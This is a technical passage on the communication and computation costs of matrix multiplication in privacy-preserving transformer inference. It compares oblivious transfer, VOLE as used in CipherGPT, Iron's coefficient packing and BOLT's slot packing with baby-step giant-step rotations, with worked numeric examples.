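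Each transfer carries k numbers. A number scaled by 2^i ends in i zeros, so only its other ℓ − i bits need to be sent. In the last row of the example, the scaled number can only be 0 or 128, so one bit is enough. The lengths run from ℓ bits down to 1 and average (ℓ + 1)/2.

There is also a fixed cost per transfer. The parties first run a small number of slow transfers based on public-key cryptography and then stretch them into millions of fast ones, a technique called OT extension. For each fast transfer, the client sends λ = 128 bits that encode its choice in disguised form. The server derives two random masks from them, p₀ and p₁, and the client can derive only the one that matches its bit. The server uses p₀ as the offset r and sends the correction p₀ + Δ − p₁. A client with bit 0 ignores the correction and keeps p₀. A client with bit 1 adds it to p₁ and gets p₀ + Δ. The server thus sends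 only one message as long as the scaled row, and the total is

mnℓ(λ + k(ℓ + 1)/2) bits.

CrypTFlow2, by Rathee and colleagues, gives the same count with the matrices transposed. It also shows the benefit of covering a whole row with one transfer. With a separate transfer for every multiplication, the parties would send the 128 bits k times as often, and a 128 × 768 by 768 × 768 product in a 64-bit ring would take 90 GB of communication instead of 18.4 GB.

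When k is large, the λ term hardly matters, and each multiplication of two numbers takes about ℓ(ℓ + 1)/2 bits of communication, or 260 bytes at ℓ = 64. Halving the ring width cuts the traffic to about a quarter. *SIRNN* (Rathee, Rathee and colleagues, 2021), a system for speech and sensor data, reduces traffic this way by giving each operation only the width it needs. Earlier protocols used one width throughout, so if one operation needed 64 bits, every operation had to use 64.

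### How well the formula fits

The table below compares the formula with published measurements. A gigabyte here is 2^30 bytes, as Lu and colleagues define it, and a megabyte is 2^20 bytes.

| Product | Ring width | Predicted | Measured | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 × 768 by 768 × 768 | 64 | 18.38 GB | 18.41 GB | Lu and colleagues |
| 1 × 50,257 by 50,257 × 768 | 64 | 9.39 GB | 9.41 GB | Lu and colleagues |
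| 128 × 768 by 768 × 768 | 32 (inferred) | 4,800 MB | 4,920 MB | Hao and colleagues |
| 128 × 64 by 64 × 128 | 32 (inferred) | 70.0 MB | 70.1 MB | Hao and colleagues |
| 32 × 8 by 8 × 16 | 32 (inferred) | 0.4 MB | 1.3 MB | Hao and colleagues |

The first two rows come from the SCI library and match the formula to within 0.2 percent. The second row, an embedding lookup for one token, also confirms that the choice bits come from the client's vector, since the formula would predict 46 GB if they came from the server's table.

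The other three rows are measurements of SIRNN, which Hao and colleagues used as a baseline for Iron. The ring width of 32 bits is inferred from the traffic. A width of 37 bits, which other systems use, would give about 6,380 MB for the large product and 92.5 MB for the middle one, far from the measured values. The measured 4,920 MB is exactly halfway between the predictions with the client as receiver (4,800 MB) and with the server as receiver (5,040 MB), so the program may have run half of the transfers in each direction. For the smallest product, the formula gives less than a third of the measured traffic, probably because it leaves out fixed set-up costs, so it is reliable only for large products.

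The formula gives about 2,800 GB for all the matrix products in the 12 layers of BERT-base, with 128 tokens and 64-bit shares. Sending this at 1 gigabit per second would take 6.7 hours.

### Where the time goes

Lu and colleagues measured 160 seconds for the 128 × 768 by 768 × 768 product at 1 gigabit per second, with 25 threads per machine, and transmission took up nearly all of that time. At 400 megabits per second, the product took 398 seconds, and transmission alone needs 395.

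Hao and colleagues used a much faster network, which carried 377 megabytes per second. Sending their 4,920 MB needed only about 14 seconds, but the product took 110 seconds, so the other 96 must have gone mainly to computation. This is plausible, since the parties have to generate a random mask for everything they send and do about 2.4 billion additions.

This result conflicts with the usual view, stated by Lu and colleagues, that OT-based products need less computation time than encrypted ones. In Hao and colleagues' test, the encrypted product took 1.7 seconds in total. A better OT program with more threads would narrow the gap, but it would need to finish more than 50 times as fast to close it, and transmission alone takes eight times as long as the whole encrypted product.

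The usual view was more accurate in 2020, when CrypTFlow2 (Rathee et al.) compared a version built with OT to one built with homomorphic encryption on large image-recognition networks. The encrypted version was always faster over a wide-area network, but neither was consistently better on a local network. The encrypted version used rotations, which take a lot of computation. Later methods for encrypted multiplication, including Iron's, avoid rotations and need much less computation. *An Efficient Private GPT Never Autoregressively Decodes* (2025) describes homomorphic encryption as the usual choice for linear layers.

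OT is still important for the steps between the products. CrypTFlow2's exact truncation sends 4,310 bits per value in a 32-bit ring, compared with 24,064 for garbled circuits, an older general-purpose technique. Truncating the 98,304 entries of the product above therefore takes about 53 MB, which is small next to 4,920 MB but more than three times the traffic of Iron's encrypted product.

### Why silent OT does not help large products

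Newer protocols reduce the fixed amount of communication per transfer. They are called silent because the parties exchange short seeds and then expand them into a long list of random transfers without further messages. BumbleBee uses one of these protocols, Ferret, for its non-linear functions. Lu and colleagues report that Ferret needs less communication but more local computation than IKNP, the older OT extension protocol used in SCI and BOLT.

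Silent OT removes nearly all of the λ term. It cannot remove the term in k, because seeds only produce random numbers, and the server still has to send a correction that turns them into its weights. For the 64-bit product above, each transfer carries 128 fixed bits and an average of 24,960 bits of corrections. Removing the fixed bits entirely would save about 96 MB out of 18.4 GB, or 0.5 percent.

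The saving is much larger when the messages are short. For a product of two single numbers, 128 of the 160.5 bits per transfer are fixed overhead, so silent OT removes about 80 percent of the communication. A comparison of two ℓ-bit numbers in CrypTFlow2 takes less than λℓ + 14ℓ bits. At ℓ = 32, this bound is 4,544 bits, and it falls to 448 without the λ term. Softmax and GELU rely heavily on comparisons, so Ferret helps BumbleBee even though BumbleBee uses encryption for its matrix products.

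### Vector oblivious linear evaluation

*CipherGPT* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a system for generating text privately with GPT-2, avoids most of the corrections when many inputs share the same weights. It uses vector oblivious linear evaluation (VOLE), which works like correlated OT with a whole number in place of the choice bit. One party inputs a number x and receives a vector w. The other receives random vectors u and v such that w = ux + v, so the parties hold shares of ux. Because u and v are random, both parties can expand their vectors from short seeds, and the amount of communication hardly depends on the vectors' length. A generalised form, subfield VOLE, handles many values of x with the same u with little overhead.

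To use VOLE for a matrix product, Hou and colleagues write XW as a sum of outer products, each multiplying one column of the client's matrix X by the matching row of the weights W. Here xⱼ is column j of X and wⱼ is row j of W.

1. Before the input is known, the parties run subfield VOLE for each j. The client gets a random column uⱼ and a random matrix Vⱼ, and the server gets Tⱼ = uⱼwⱼ + Vⱼ.
2. When the input arrives, the client sends xⱼ − uⱼ for every j.
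3. The server computes (xⱼ − uⱼ)wⱼ + Tⱼ, which equals xⱼwⱼ + Vⱼ. The client takes −Vⱼ as its share, and both parties add up their results over all j.

The client sends only one masked number for each entry of X, as with a Beaver triple, but there is no dealer and the server never sends its weights in masked form.

The drawback is the work needed to set up VOLE in the first step. The parties use homomorphic encryption for this, and the number of ciphertexts grows with the size of the weight matrix but not with the number of rows in X. The method is therefore worthwhile only when very many rows share one setup, more than a single text of 128 or 256 tokens provides.

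CipherGPT gets more rows by combining the preparation for many generated tokens. It runs the whole model again for each new token, with a 256-row input and the same weights each time. Each input depends on the tokens generated before it, but the VOLE step uses only the weights and random numbers. The parties can therefore prepare 256 products at once, before the later inputs exist, and use them one after another.

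Hou and colleagues measured the multiplication of a 256 × 768 matrix by a 768 × 768 matrix with 37-bit shares. When they prepared 256 products together, each took 1.6 seconds and used 8.2 MB of traffic on average. Iron's method took 2.1 times as long and used 3.8 times as much traffic. With 1,024 products, those ratios rose to 2.5 and 11.2. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that readers may consider the comparison unfair, since Iron does not combine products, but argue that it reflects how GPT models work.

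### How many rows are enough

The two tests cover 65,536 and 262,144 rows. Lu and colleagues say that VOLE needs about ten million rows, 38 times as many as in the larger test, to achieve low communication per row. Hou and colleagues' ratios imply that VOLE sends a fixed 1.85 GB or so per weight matrix, plus about 1 MB per product for the masked input. On those numbers, VOLE sends less data than Iron after about 60 products, or 16,000 rows. At 262,144 rows, the fixed communication still adds about 7 kB per row, twice the size of the masked row. At ten million rows, it adds around 5 percent of the masked row's size. The two papers are therefore compatible if ten million is roughly the number of rows at which the fixed communication becomes negligible, which is far more than VOLE needs to send less data than Iron.

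BumbleBee, however, is now a better comparison than Iron. Its encrypted product needs 5 MB for 128 rows in a wider ring, so the advantage at 256 tokens has nearly disappeared. The row counts also depend on processing all 256 rows again for each token, as CipherGPT does. Ordinary language-model software stores the keys and values of earlier tokens and processes only one new row per token, so generating 1,024 tokens would supply about 1,024 rows, far below the break-even point.

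VOLE also doesn't replace encryption for every product. CipherGPT uses Iron's encryption method for attention products, because neither matrix is known in advance, and for the final product that scores all 50,257 words in the vocabulary, which has only one row per generated token.

The effect on the whole system was small. CipherGPT needed 24 minutes and 93 GB per token on a single thread, and matrix products accounted for 19 percent of the time but less than 3 percent of the traffic. If Iron's method needed 3.8 times as much traffic for every weight product, using it would have raised the total by only about 3 GB.

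*An Efficient Private GPT Never Autoregressively Decodes* later introduced another way to process generated tokens together. It observes that a secure protocol takes about as long for several tokens as for one. The client therefore drafts several tokens with a public model, and the private model checks them all in one secure run. The speedup depends on how many drafted tokens the private model accepts.

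## Encrypted multiplication by polynomial coefficients, as in Iron

With oblivious transfer, the server sends a correction for every multiplication of two numbers, so large matrix products take gigabytes of traffic. A homomorphic scheme multiplies polynomials with thousands of coefficients in one operation. If the parties place the matrix entries in the right coefficients, that operation can perform most of the arithmetic in a matrix product. Hao and colleagues used this method, called coefficient packing, for the matrix products in Iron.

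### Inner products inside a polynomial product

To multiply two polynomials, one multiplies every term of one by every term of the other and adds up the terms with the same power of x. In the product of a₀ + a₁x + … and b₀ + b₁x + …, the coefficient of x^(n−1) is

a₀bₙ₋₁ + a₁bₙ₋₂ + … + aₙ₋₁b₀.

Each entry of a matrix product is an inner product of a row and a column. A coefficient of a polynomial product is a similar sum, but it takes one of the two lists in reverse order. Reversing that list beforehand makes one coefficient equal the inner product. For [1, 2] and [5, 6], reversing the first list gives the polynomials 2 + x and 5 + 6x, whose product is 10 + 17x + 6x². The coefficient of x is the inner product, 1 × 5 + 2 × 6 = 17, and the other coefficients are not needed.

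Cheetah, a system for private image recognition that Huang, Lu and colleagues published in 2022, uses this to multiply a whole matrix by a vector. It reverses each row of the matrix and places the rows one after another in a single polynomial. To multiply [[1, 2], [3, 4]] by [5, 6], it computes

(2 + x + 4x² + 3x³)(5 + 6x) = 10 + 17x + 26x² + 39x³ + 18x⁴.

The coefficients of x and x³ are the two entries of the answer, 17 and 39. The coefficient of x² is 1 × 6 + 4 × 5, which mixes the two rows and is not needed.

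A transformer multiplies matrices by matrices, because its input has one row per token. Cheetah has to treat each row as a separate vector with its own ciphertext, so 128 tokens take at least 128 ciphertexts even if the numbers would fit into far fewer.

### Iron's two packing functions

Iron packs both matrices so that one polynomial product gives every entry of the result. Let X be an m × n matrix and Y an n × k matrix, with rows and columns numbered from 0. The packing rules are:

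- X[i, j] becomes the coefficient of x to the power i·n·k + (n − 1) − j.
- Y[i, j] becomes the coefficient of x to the power j·n + i.

The columns of Y follow one another without gaps. The entries within each row of X are reversed, and the rows start n·k positions apart, which leaves room for a full row of results. All other coefficients are zero. Entry [i, j] of the product XY then appears at the power i·n·k + (j + 1)·n − 1.

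Each product X[i, a] × Y[b, j] appears at the power equal to the output position for [i, j] plus b − a. If a = b, the product belongs to entry [i, j] and appears at its output position. Otherwise, it is 1 to n − 1 positions away, and because output positions are exactly n apart, it can't fall on another one either.

The method works as long as m·n·k is no larger than N, the number of coefficients. The highest power in the product is m·n·k + n − 2, so a few terms can reach power N or higher and wrap around with a changed sign. These terms land at position n − 2 or below, so they don't affect the outputs, which start at position n − 1.

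Hao and colleagues illustrate the packing with X = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and Y = [[5, 7, 9], [6, 8, 10]]. Coefficients are modulo 32, which corresponds to a ring width of 5 bits, and polynomials are modulo x¹⁶ + 1. Here m = 2, n = 2 and k = 3, so the rows of X start six positions apart:

X becomes 2 + x + 4x⁶ + 3x⁷.

Y becomes 5 + 6x + 7x² + 8x³ + 9x⁴ + 10x⁵.

The product of these two polynomials has 13 non-zero coefficients.

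| Power of x | Sum of products | Modulo 32 | Entry of XY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 5 | 10 | unused |
| 1 | 2 × 6 + 1 × 5 | 17 | [0, 0] |
| 2 | 2 × 7 + 1 × 6 | 20 | unused |
| 3 | 2 × 8 + 1 × 7 | 23 | [0, 1] |
| 4 | 2 × 9 + 1 × 8 | 26 | unused |
| 5 | 2 × 10 + 1 × 9 | 29 | [0, 2] |
| 6 | 1 × 10 + 4 × 5 | 30 | unused |
| 7 | 4 × 6 + 3 × 5 | 7 | [1, 0] |
| 8 | 4 × 7 + 3 × 6 | 14 | unused |
| 9 | 4 × 8 + 3 × 7 | 21 | [1, 1] |
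| 10 | 4 × 9 + 3 × 8 | 28 | unused |
| 11 | 4 × 10 + 3 × 9 | 3 | [1, 2] |
| 12 | 3 × 10 | 30 | unused |

The odd powers give [[17, 23, 29], [7, 21, 3]]. The second row is 39, 53 and 67 reduced modulo 32.

### The protocol, message by message

Suppose the server holds X and the client holds Y, and they want additive shares of XY. The protocol takes one message in each direction:

1. The client packs Y into a polynomial, encrypts it and sends the ciphertext to the server.
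2. The server packs X into a polynomial, leaves it unencrypted, and multiplies the ciphertext by it. The result is an encryption of the polynomial in the table.
3. The server draws a polynomial with 16 random coefficients modulo 32, subtracts it under encryption and sends the result to the client.
4. The client decrypts the reply and keeps the coefficients at the six output positions. The server keeps the same six coefficients of its random polynomial.

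If the server's random coefficients at the output positions are 9, 30, 12, 25, 11 and 16, the client decrypts 8, 25, 17, 14, 10 and 19. The pairs add up to 17, 23, 29, 7, 21 and 3 modulo 32.

The server masks all 16 coefficients, although the parties use only six. If it masked only those six, the client would see 10 at position 0. The client knows that this is its own 5 times one of the server's numbers, so it could work out that the number is 2. The mask does not hide the noise, so the server also needs noise flooding.

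In a weight product X₀W, the client's matrix is on the left instead of the right. The same method works because polynomial multiplication is commutative. The client can pack X₀ by the rule for left-hand matrices and encrypt the resulting polynomial, while the server packs W by the rule for right-hand matrices.

### Splitting large matrices into windows

The matrices in a transformer are far too large for one polynomial. Multiplying a 128 × 768 input by the 768 × 64 query weights of one head takes m·n·k ≈ 6.3 million multiplications, but the packing allows at most N = 8,192. The parties therefore cut the matrices into blocks. They choose a window of m′ × n′ × k′ with m′·n′·k′ ≤ N, so that an m′ × n′ block of the input and an n′ × k′ block of the weights fit the packing. If the window does not divide the matrices evenly, they pad the blocks at the edges with zeros.

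A window of 128 × 32 × 2 uses all 8,192 positions. The client cuts its input into 24 blocks of 32 columns and sends each block as one ciphertext. The server cuts the weights into blocks of 32 rows and 2 columns, which gives 24 × 32 = 768 blocks. To compute two columns of the result, it multiplies each of the 24 ciphertexts by the matching weight block and adds the 24 encrypted products. It does this 32 times and returns 32 ciphertexts. The totals of 56 ciphertexts and 768 multiplications match those Pang and colleagues give for Iron.

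A window with more input columns lets the client send fewer ciphertexts, but each reply can hold fewer output columns.

| Window | Ciphertexts from client | Ciphertexts from server | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 × 64 × 1 | 12 | 64 | 76 |
| 128 × 32 × 2 | 24 | 32 | 56 |
| 128 × 16 × 4 | 48 | 16 | 64 |
| 128 × 8 × 8 | 96 | 8 | 104 |

Only 128 × 2 = 256 of the 8,192 coefficients in each of the server's replies are useful, or about 3 percent. The whole result has 8,192 entries and would fit into one ciphertext, but the server sends 32. The client's ciphertexts are half full because the packing leaves gaps between the rows.

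In general, the parties exchange (m/m′)(n/n′ + k/k′) ciphertexts. This number is smallest, at about 2√(mnk/N), when one window holds all m rows and n/n′ equals k/k′. Cheetah's method corresponds to m′ = 1 and needs about 2m√(nk/N) ciphertexts, so Iron reduces the number by a factor of √m, or about 11 for 128 tokens.

The square root also means that Iron needs fewer ciphertexts per row when it multiplies many rows at once. For a 768 × 768 weight matrix and N = 8,192, 128 rows take 192 ciphertexts, but a single row takes 18, which is 12 times as many per row. This is a disadvantage for language models that generate text one token at a time.

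### No rotations and no change of modulus

With slot packing, a multiplication leaves each product in its own slot, so the server has to rotate the ciphertext to add products from different slots. Polynomial multiplication includes this addition, so Iron needs no rotations or key switching.

Coefficient encoding, unlike slot encoding, also works modulo 2^ℓ. The client can encrypt its additive shares directly, and the decrypted results are again additive shares modulo 2^ℓ, so Iron avoids the conversions that BOLT needs.

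In exchange for these two advantages, the server sends sparse replies. To combine several of them into one full ciphertext, the server would have to move coefficients around, and Iron has no operation for that.

### Attention products by two encrypted calls

To multiply the queries Q by the keys K, Hao and colleagues run the same protocol twice, once for each of the cross terms Q₀K₁ᵀ and Q₁K₀ᵀ. Each party then adds its local product, Q₀K₀ᵀ or Q₁K₁ᵀ, to its shares. The parties multiply the attention weights by the values in the same way.

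Liu and Liu (2023), in *LLMs Can Understand Encrypted Prompt*, restate this procedure and add a way to keep the two parties' roles fixed. The client's matrix is on the left in one cross term and on the right in the other, but the parties can transpose both matrices where necessary so that the client always encrypts and decrypts while the server does the homomorphic work. The client then needs only one key pair, and the server never has to send its own data in encrypted form.

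The server multiplies by a random share here instead of model weights. Weights are small fixed-point numbers, but a share can take any value up to 2^ℓ, so multiplying by it increases the noise much more. The ciphertext modulus q must be large enough for this case, even though most multiplications in the model involve weights.

With 12 heads and two cross terms each, the parties make 24 encrypted calls to multiply queries by keys and another 24 to multiply attention weights by values. The measurements in Iron's paper imply about 42 MB for multiplying attention weights by values, compared with 4,918 MB in the version by Pang and colleagues, which used secret sharing.

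### Measurements of single products

Hao and colleagues tested three matrix shapes on the fast network they used for SIRNN, with a round-trip delay of 0.8 milliseconds. They gave Iron the same encryption parameters as Cheetah.

| Product | Iron, time (s) | Iron, traffic (MB) | Cheetah, time (s) | Cheetah, traffic (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 8 by 8 × 16 | 0.006 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 2.79 |
| 128 × 64 by 64 × 128 | 0.066 | 1.74 | 0.77 | 14.78 |
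| 128 × 768 by 768 × 768 | 1.71 | 15.45 | 6.10 | 134.37 |

For the largest product, Iron sent 8.7 times less data than Cheetah, somewhat below the theoretical factor of 11, and about 318 times less than SIRNN's product based on oblivious transfer. Iron was 3.6 times as fast as Cheetah. The speedup is smaller than the reduction in data because both methods need about mnk/N homomorphic multiplications, so Iron saves time mainly by encrypting, sending and decrypting fewer ciphertexts.

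Almost all of the 1.71 seconds was computation, since sending 15.45 MB over this network takes only 0.04 seconds. Even at 100 megabits per second, sending it would take about 1.2 seconds.

The traffic figures also indicate that the test used N = 4,096. With that value, the three products need 2, 32 and 288 ciphertexts if the windows are powers of two, and the measured traffic is 54 or 55 kB per ciphertext for all three. With N = 8,192, it would range from 55 to 80 kB. A polynomial with 4,096 coefficients of about 105 bits takes 54 kB, and a ciphertext consists of two such polynomials, so the parties apparently send only half of each ciphertext. The client can do this because one of the two polynomials in a fresh ciphertext is random and can be replaced by a short seed. Liu and Liu point out that the server can omit most of one polynomial in its replies, because the client needs few of its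 coefficients.

The same rule explains the 30 MB quoted earlier for this product with 64-bit shares. Those shares need N = 8,192 and a 147-bit modulus, and 192 half-ciphertexts of that size come to 28.9 MB. Iron's figure is lower because it uses a narrower ring and smaller encryption parameters, not because it packs better.

### The share of matrix products in a whole layer

In complete BERT models, Hao and colleagues found that the linear part of a layer accounted for 12 to 13 percent of the traffic. Its share of the running time rose from 16 percent in BERT-Tiny, with layers of width 128, to 24 percent in BERT-Large, with layers of width 1,024. Softmax, GELU and layer normalisation accounted for the rest of the traffic and running time.

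Even these proportions overstate the time and traffic used by the matrix products, because they include truncation, which reduces the precision of the results. In one layer of BERT-base, the products alone took 22.1 of 168.4 seconds (13 percent) and 198 of 6,532 MB of traffic (3 percent). Truncation took 14.9 seconds and 627 MB, about three times as much traffic as the products.

From the measurements of single products, we can estimate how the 198 MB of traffic and 22.1 seconds divide, assuming that time grows with the number of multiplications and traffic grows with the square root of that number.

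| Products in one BERT-base layer | Traffic (MB) | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Query, key, value and output weights | 62 | 6.8 |
| Two feed-forward products | 62 | 13.7 |
| Queries by keys, 24 calls | 42 | 1.6 |
| Attention weights by values, 24 calls | 42 | 1.6 |
| Estimated total | 207 | 23.7 |
| Measured total | 198 | 22.1 |

The totals agree to within about 7 percent, which supports the assumption that the measured layer also used encryption for its attention products. Without them, the estimated traffic would be 124 MB. Attention products make up only 5.3 percent of the multiplications in cross terms but cause about 40 percent of the traffic, because their small matrices use ciphertexts inefficiently and a layer needs 48 calls to multiply them. They take about 13 percent of the time.

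Liu and Liu got similar results with their own program, which ran the homomorphic operations on a graphics processor. In BERT-Tiny, matrix products took 3.75 of the 14.0 seconds and 111 of the 1,814 MB. Like MPCFormer's developers, they responded by simplifying the non-linear functions.

One of Iron's optimisations does not work. Layer normalisation ends by multiplying each column by a scale factor, and Hao and colleagues multiplied these factors into the next weight matrix to save a step. Pang and colleagues found that this makes the model's answers close to random guesses, because a transformer also adds the normalised rows directly to the output of a later layer, and those rows never pass through the adjusted weights. They confirmed the flaw with Hao and colleagues, but it does not affect the matrix protocol itself.

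### Making matrix triples without a dealer

Hao and colleagues also suggest using the protocol offline to make Beaver triples for matrices, which would remove the need for the dealer in MPCFormer's method. Each party draws random shares of A and B. The parties compute shares of the cross terms A₀B₁ and A₁B₀ with two encrypted multiplications. Each party then adds its local product, A₀B₀ or A₁B₁, to get its share of C = AB, and neither party learns A or B. When the input arrives, they use the triple as if a dealer had supplied it.

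A weight product needs only one call to the encrypted protocol, because the server already knows W. Before the input arrives, the client draws a random matrix A, and the parties use the protocol to obtain shares of AW. In the online phase, the client sends X₀ − A. The server multiplies this by W without encryption and adds the result to its share of AW, which gives the parties shares of X₀W. For a 128 × 768 input with 64-bit shares, the online message is 0.8 MB.

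Iron's paper outlines this approach but does not measure it. For support, it cites earlier research that moved about 99 percent of the cryptographic work for image-recognition networks to the offline phase. The total work does not shrink, since the parties still run the full encrypted protocol for every product and need a new A for each inference. The client gets its answer sooner only if the two parties have idle time before the request, which a server with a constant stream of requests does not have.

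## Encrypted multiplication by slots and rotations, as in BOLT

Iron avoids rotations, but only about 3 percent of the coefficients in its replies are useful. BOLT, published in 2024, completely fills the ciphertexts sent in both directions, but the server does more work because it has to rotate them. To multiply a 128 × 768 input by the 768 × 64 query weights of one head, the parties exchange 13 ciphertexts in BOLT, compared with 56 in Iron. BOLT also keeps the queries, keys and values encrypted on the server and multiplies the ciphertexts by each other, so its attention products have no cross terms.

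### Slots

A polynomial can be described by its coefficients or by its values at N fixed points, and slot packing uses the values. The client finds the polynomial whose values at those points are the entries of its vector, and encrypts it. When the server multiplies two such polynomials, it multiplies their values at every point, so each entry of one vector is multiplied only by the matching entry of the other.

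The points must be roots of X^N + 1 so that the values don't change when the server replaces X^N by −1. With N = 2 and numbers modulo 5, the points 2 and 3 work, since 2² = 4 and 3² = 9 both equal −1. At these points, 3X has the values 1 and 4, and 2 + 3X has the values 3 and 1. The product of the two polynomials is 6X + 9X², which reduces to 1 + X. Its values are 3 and 4, which match the products 1 × 3 and 4 × 1.

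No such points exist modulo 2^ℓ. The N-th power of a root must equal −1, so the root must be odd. Since N is even, that power is also the square of an odd number, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, while −1 leaves 3. A prime modulus t has the necessary roots if t − 1 is a multiple of 2N, the condition Lu and colleagues give for slot encoding. With N = 8,192, t − 1 must be a multiple of 16,384.

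The slots form two rows of N/2 entries each. A rotation shifts both rows cyclically, and a related operation swaps them. *GAZELLE* (Juvekar, Vaikuntanathan and Chandrakasan, 2018), which describes a system for private image recognition, reports timings for the basic operations with 2,048 slots. An addition took 5 microseconds, a multiplication by a plaintext took 10, and a rotation took 268, about 27 times as long as the multiplication.

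### Diagonals instead of rows

An inner product is a sum of products, and with slot packing these products are in different slots. The server can add them up by rotating the ciphertext by half the vector's length and adding the result to the original, then repeating this on the sum with a quarter of the length, and so on. For 1,024 entries this takes ten rotations. The server has to do this for every row of the weight matrix, and each result is in a separate ciphertext.

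The diagonal method, which Juvekar and colleagues credit to Halevi and Shoup, avoids these sums within a ciphertext. *Network and Compiler Optimizations for Efficient Linear Algebra Kernels* (Garimella, Neda and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a 4 × 4 matrix, filled row by row with the numbers 1 to 16, and the encrypted vector (1, 2, 3, 4). The server reads the weights along diagonals that wrap around the edge of the matrix and multiplies each diagonal by a rotated copy of the vector.

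| Rotation | Diagonal of weights | Rotated vector | Product in each slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 6, 11, 16 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 12, 33, 64 |
| 1 | 2, 7, 12, 13 | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 4, 21, 48, 13 |
| 2 | 3, 8, 9, 14 | 3, 4, 1, 2 | 9, 32, 9, 28 |
| 3 | 4, 5, 10, 15 | 4, 1, 2, 3 | 16, 5, 20, 45 |

The four products add up to (30, 70, 110, 150), the full result in one ciphertext. The terms of each entry are already in the same slot, so the server needs only the three rotations of the input.

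Gazelle uses a hybrid of the two methods for matrices with fewer rows than columns. The hybrid works well for a single vector, but a transformer's input has one row per token, and each row would need its own ciphertext.

### Whole columns as units

BOLT applies the diagonal method to whole columns. In a product XW, each output column is a sum of the columns of X, weighted by the entries of one column of W. The client therefore places the columns of X one after another in the slots of a ciphertext. The server repeats each weight once per token, so one slot-by-slot multiplication scales every column in the ciphertext by its own weight.

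If X = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and W = [[5, 7], [6, 8]], the client encrypts the columns of X as (1, 3, 2, 4). The server multiplies this by (5, 5, 8, 8) to get (5, 15, 16, 32). It then rotates the ciphertext by one column to (2, 4, 1, 3) and multiplies by (6, 6, 7, 7) to get (12, 24, 7, 21). The sum of the two products is (17, 39, 23, 53), which contains the two columns of XW. The output is arranged like the input, with no gaps.

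With 128 tokens, a ciphertext of 8,192 slots holds 64 columns. The 768 input columns fill 12 ciphertexts, and the 64 output columns of one head fill one. The server uses 64 diagonals for each input ciphertext, so it performs 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications and 12 × 63 = 756 rotations.

Pang and colleagues compare these counts with those for Iron and Gazelle. Their count for Gazelle appears to assume the plain diagonal method for each token. Juvekar and colleagues' formulas for the hybrid method give much lower counts, shown in the second row.

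| Method for 128 × 768 by 768 × 64 | Ciphertexts | Multiplications | Rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gazelle, as counted by Pang and colleagues | 1,664 | 98,304 | 96,768 |
| Gazelle, hybrid method (calculated) | 256 | 1,024 | 1,792 |
| Iron | 56 | 768 | 0 |
| BOLT, rotating every input | 13 | 768 | 756 |
| BOLT, with baby steps and giant steps | 13 | 768 | 43 |

Even against the hybrid method, BOLT needs about 20 times fewer ciphertexts.

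### Baby steps and giant steps

The last row of the table depends on a technique that splits each rotation into a small step and a large one. In the 4 × 4 example, the server can write rotation 3 as rotation 1 followed by rotation 2. It proceeds as follows:

1. It rotates the encrypted vector once, to (2, 3, 4, 1). This is the baby step.
2. It multiplies the first two diagonals by the original and the rotated vector, as before. The sum is (5, 33, 81, 77).
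3. It rotates the other two diagonals by two places, to (9, 14, 3, 8) and (10, 15, 4, 5). These are the server's own unencrypted weights, so it can do this in advance at almost no cost.
4. It multiplies them by the same two vectors and adds the results, which gives (29, 73, 25, 37).
5. It rotates this sum by two places, to (25, 37, 29, 73). This is the giant step.
6. It adds the two sums and gets (30, 70, 110, 150).

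The server has rotated ciphertexts twice instead of three times. The saving grows with size because the server can do each giant step once for all the products that need it.

In a matrix product they can share it across input ciphertexts too. Suppose the input fills I ciphertexts and the output fills O, and the server splits the 64 column shifts into b baby steps and g giant steps, with b × g = 64. It then needs

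I(b − 1) + O(g − 1)

rotations. For one head, I = 12 and O = 1, and the best choice is b = 2 and g = 32, which gives 12 + 31 = 43. Most of the drop from 756 comes from adding before rotating. With no baby steps at all (b = 1), the server would need 63 rotations.

The same formula reproduces Pang and colleagues' counts for all the weight products in a layer.

| Weight product | Input and output ciphertexts | Baby and giant steps | Rotations | Rotations of inputs only |
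|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys and values | 12 and 36 | 16 and 4 | 288 | 756 |
| Output projection | 12 and 12 | 8 and 8 | 168 | 756 |
| Feed-forward, widening | 12 and 48 | 16 and 4 | 324 | 756 |
| Feed-forward, narrowing | 48 and 12 | 4 and 16 | 324 | 3,024 |

A layer needs 1,104 rotations instead of 5,292, alongside 110,592 plaintext multiplications. With Gazelle's timings as a rough guide, rotations would take about 21 percent of the computing time for these products, down from 56 percent.

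The split with the fewest rotations is not always the fastest. A rotation in Gazelle took 268 microseconds, of which 231 were spent splitting the ciphertext into pieces. The server can reuse these pieces when it rotates the same ciphertext again, which is called hoisting. Hoisting makes each baby step after the first much faster but does not help with giant steps, which act on different ciphertexts. At Gazelle's timings, eight baby steps and eight giant steps would take about 7.6 milliseconds for one head, compared with 11.5 for the split that needs only 43 rotations.

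Garimella and colleagues tested baby steps and giant steps on single vectors, using the CKKS scheme. For the first feed-forward matrix of the eight-billion-weight Llama 3 model, the method took 272 rotations, compared with 24,579 for row-by-row multiplication. It ran up to 13.7 times as fast.

### Two encrypted matrices

The server cannot repeat or rearrange the entries of an encrypted matrix as freely as it can those of its own weights. BOLT therefore uses different methods for the two attention products.

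To multiply the queries Q by the transposed keys K, the server starts with both matrices packed by columns. Let Q = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and K = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], so the correct scores are [[17, 23], [39, 53]]. The ciphertexts hold (1, 3, 2, 4) and (5, 7, 6, 8). Their slot-by-slot product is (5, 21, 12, 32), and adding its two columns gives (17, 53), the main diagonal of the score matrix. In effect, the server sums the outer products of matching columns of Q and K, one diagonal at a time.

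For the other diagonal, the server needs to rotate each column of K separately to get (7, 5, 8, 6). BFV can't do this, because its rotations move entries from one column into the next. The server can only rotate the whole vector, either left to get (7, 6, 8, 5) or right to get (8, 5, 7, 6). Each version has the correct entries in half of its slots. The server could multiply each version by a mask of ones and zeros to keep the correct entries, then add the results, but masking adds another multiplication in sequence.

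BOLT postpones masking until after the multiplications and additions. The server multiplies Q by both incorrect versions and adds up the columns, which gives (23, 38) and (22, 39). Of these numbers, only 23 and 39 are correct. One mask keeps them and removes the other two, which leaves space for the remaining diagonals.

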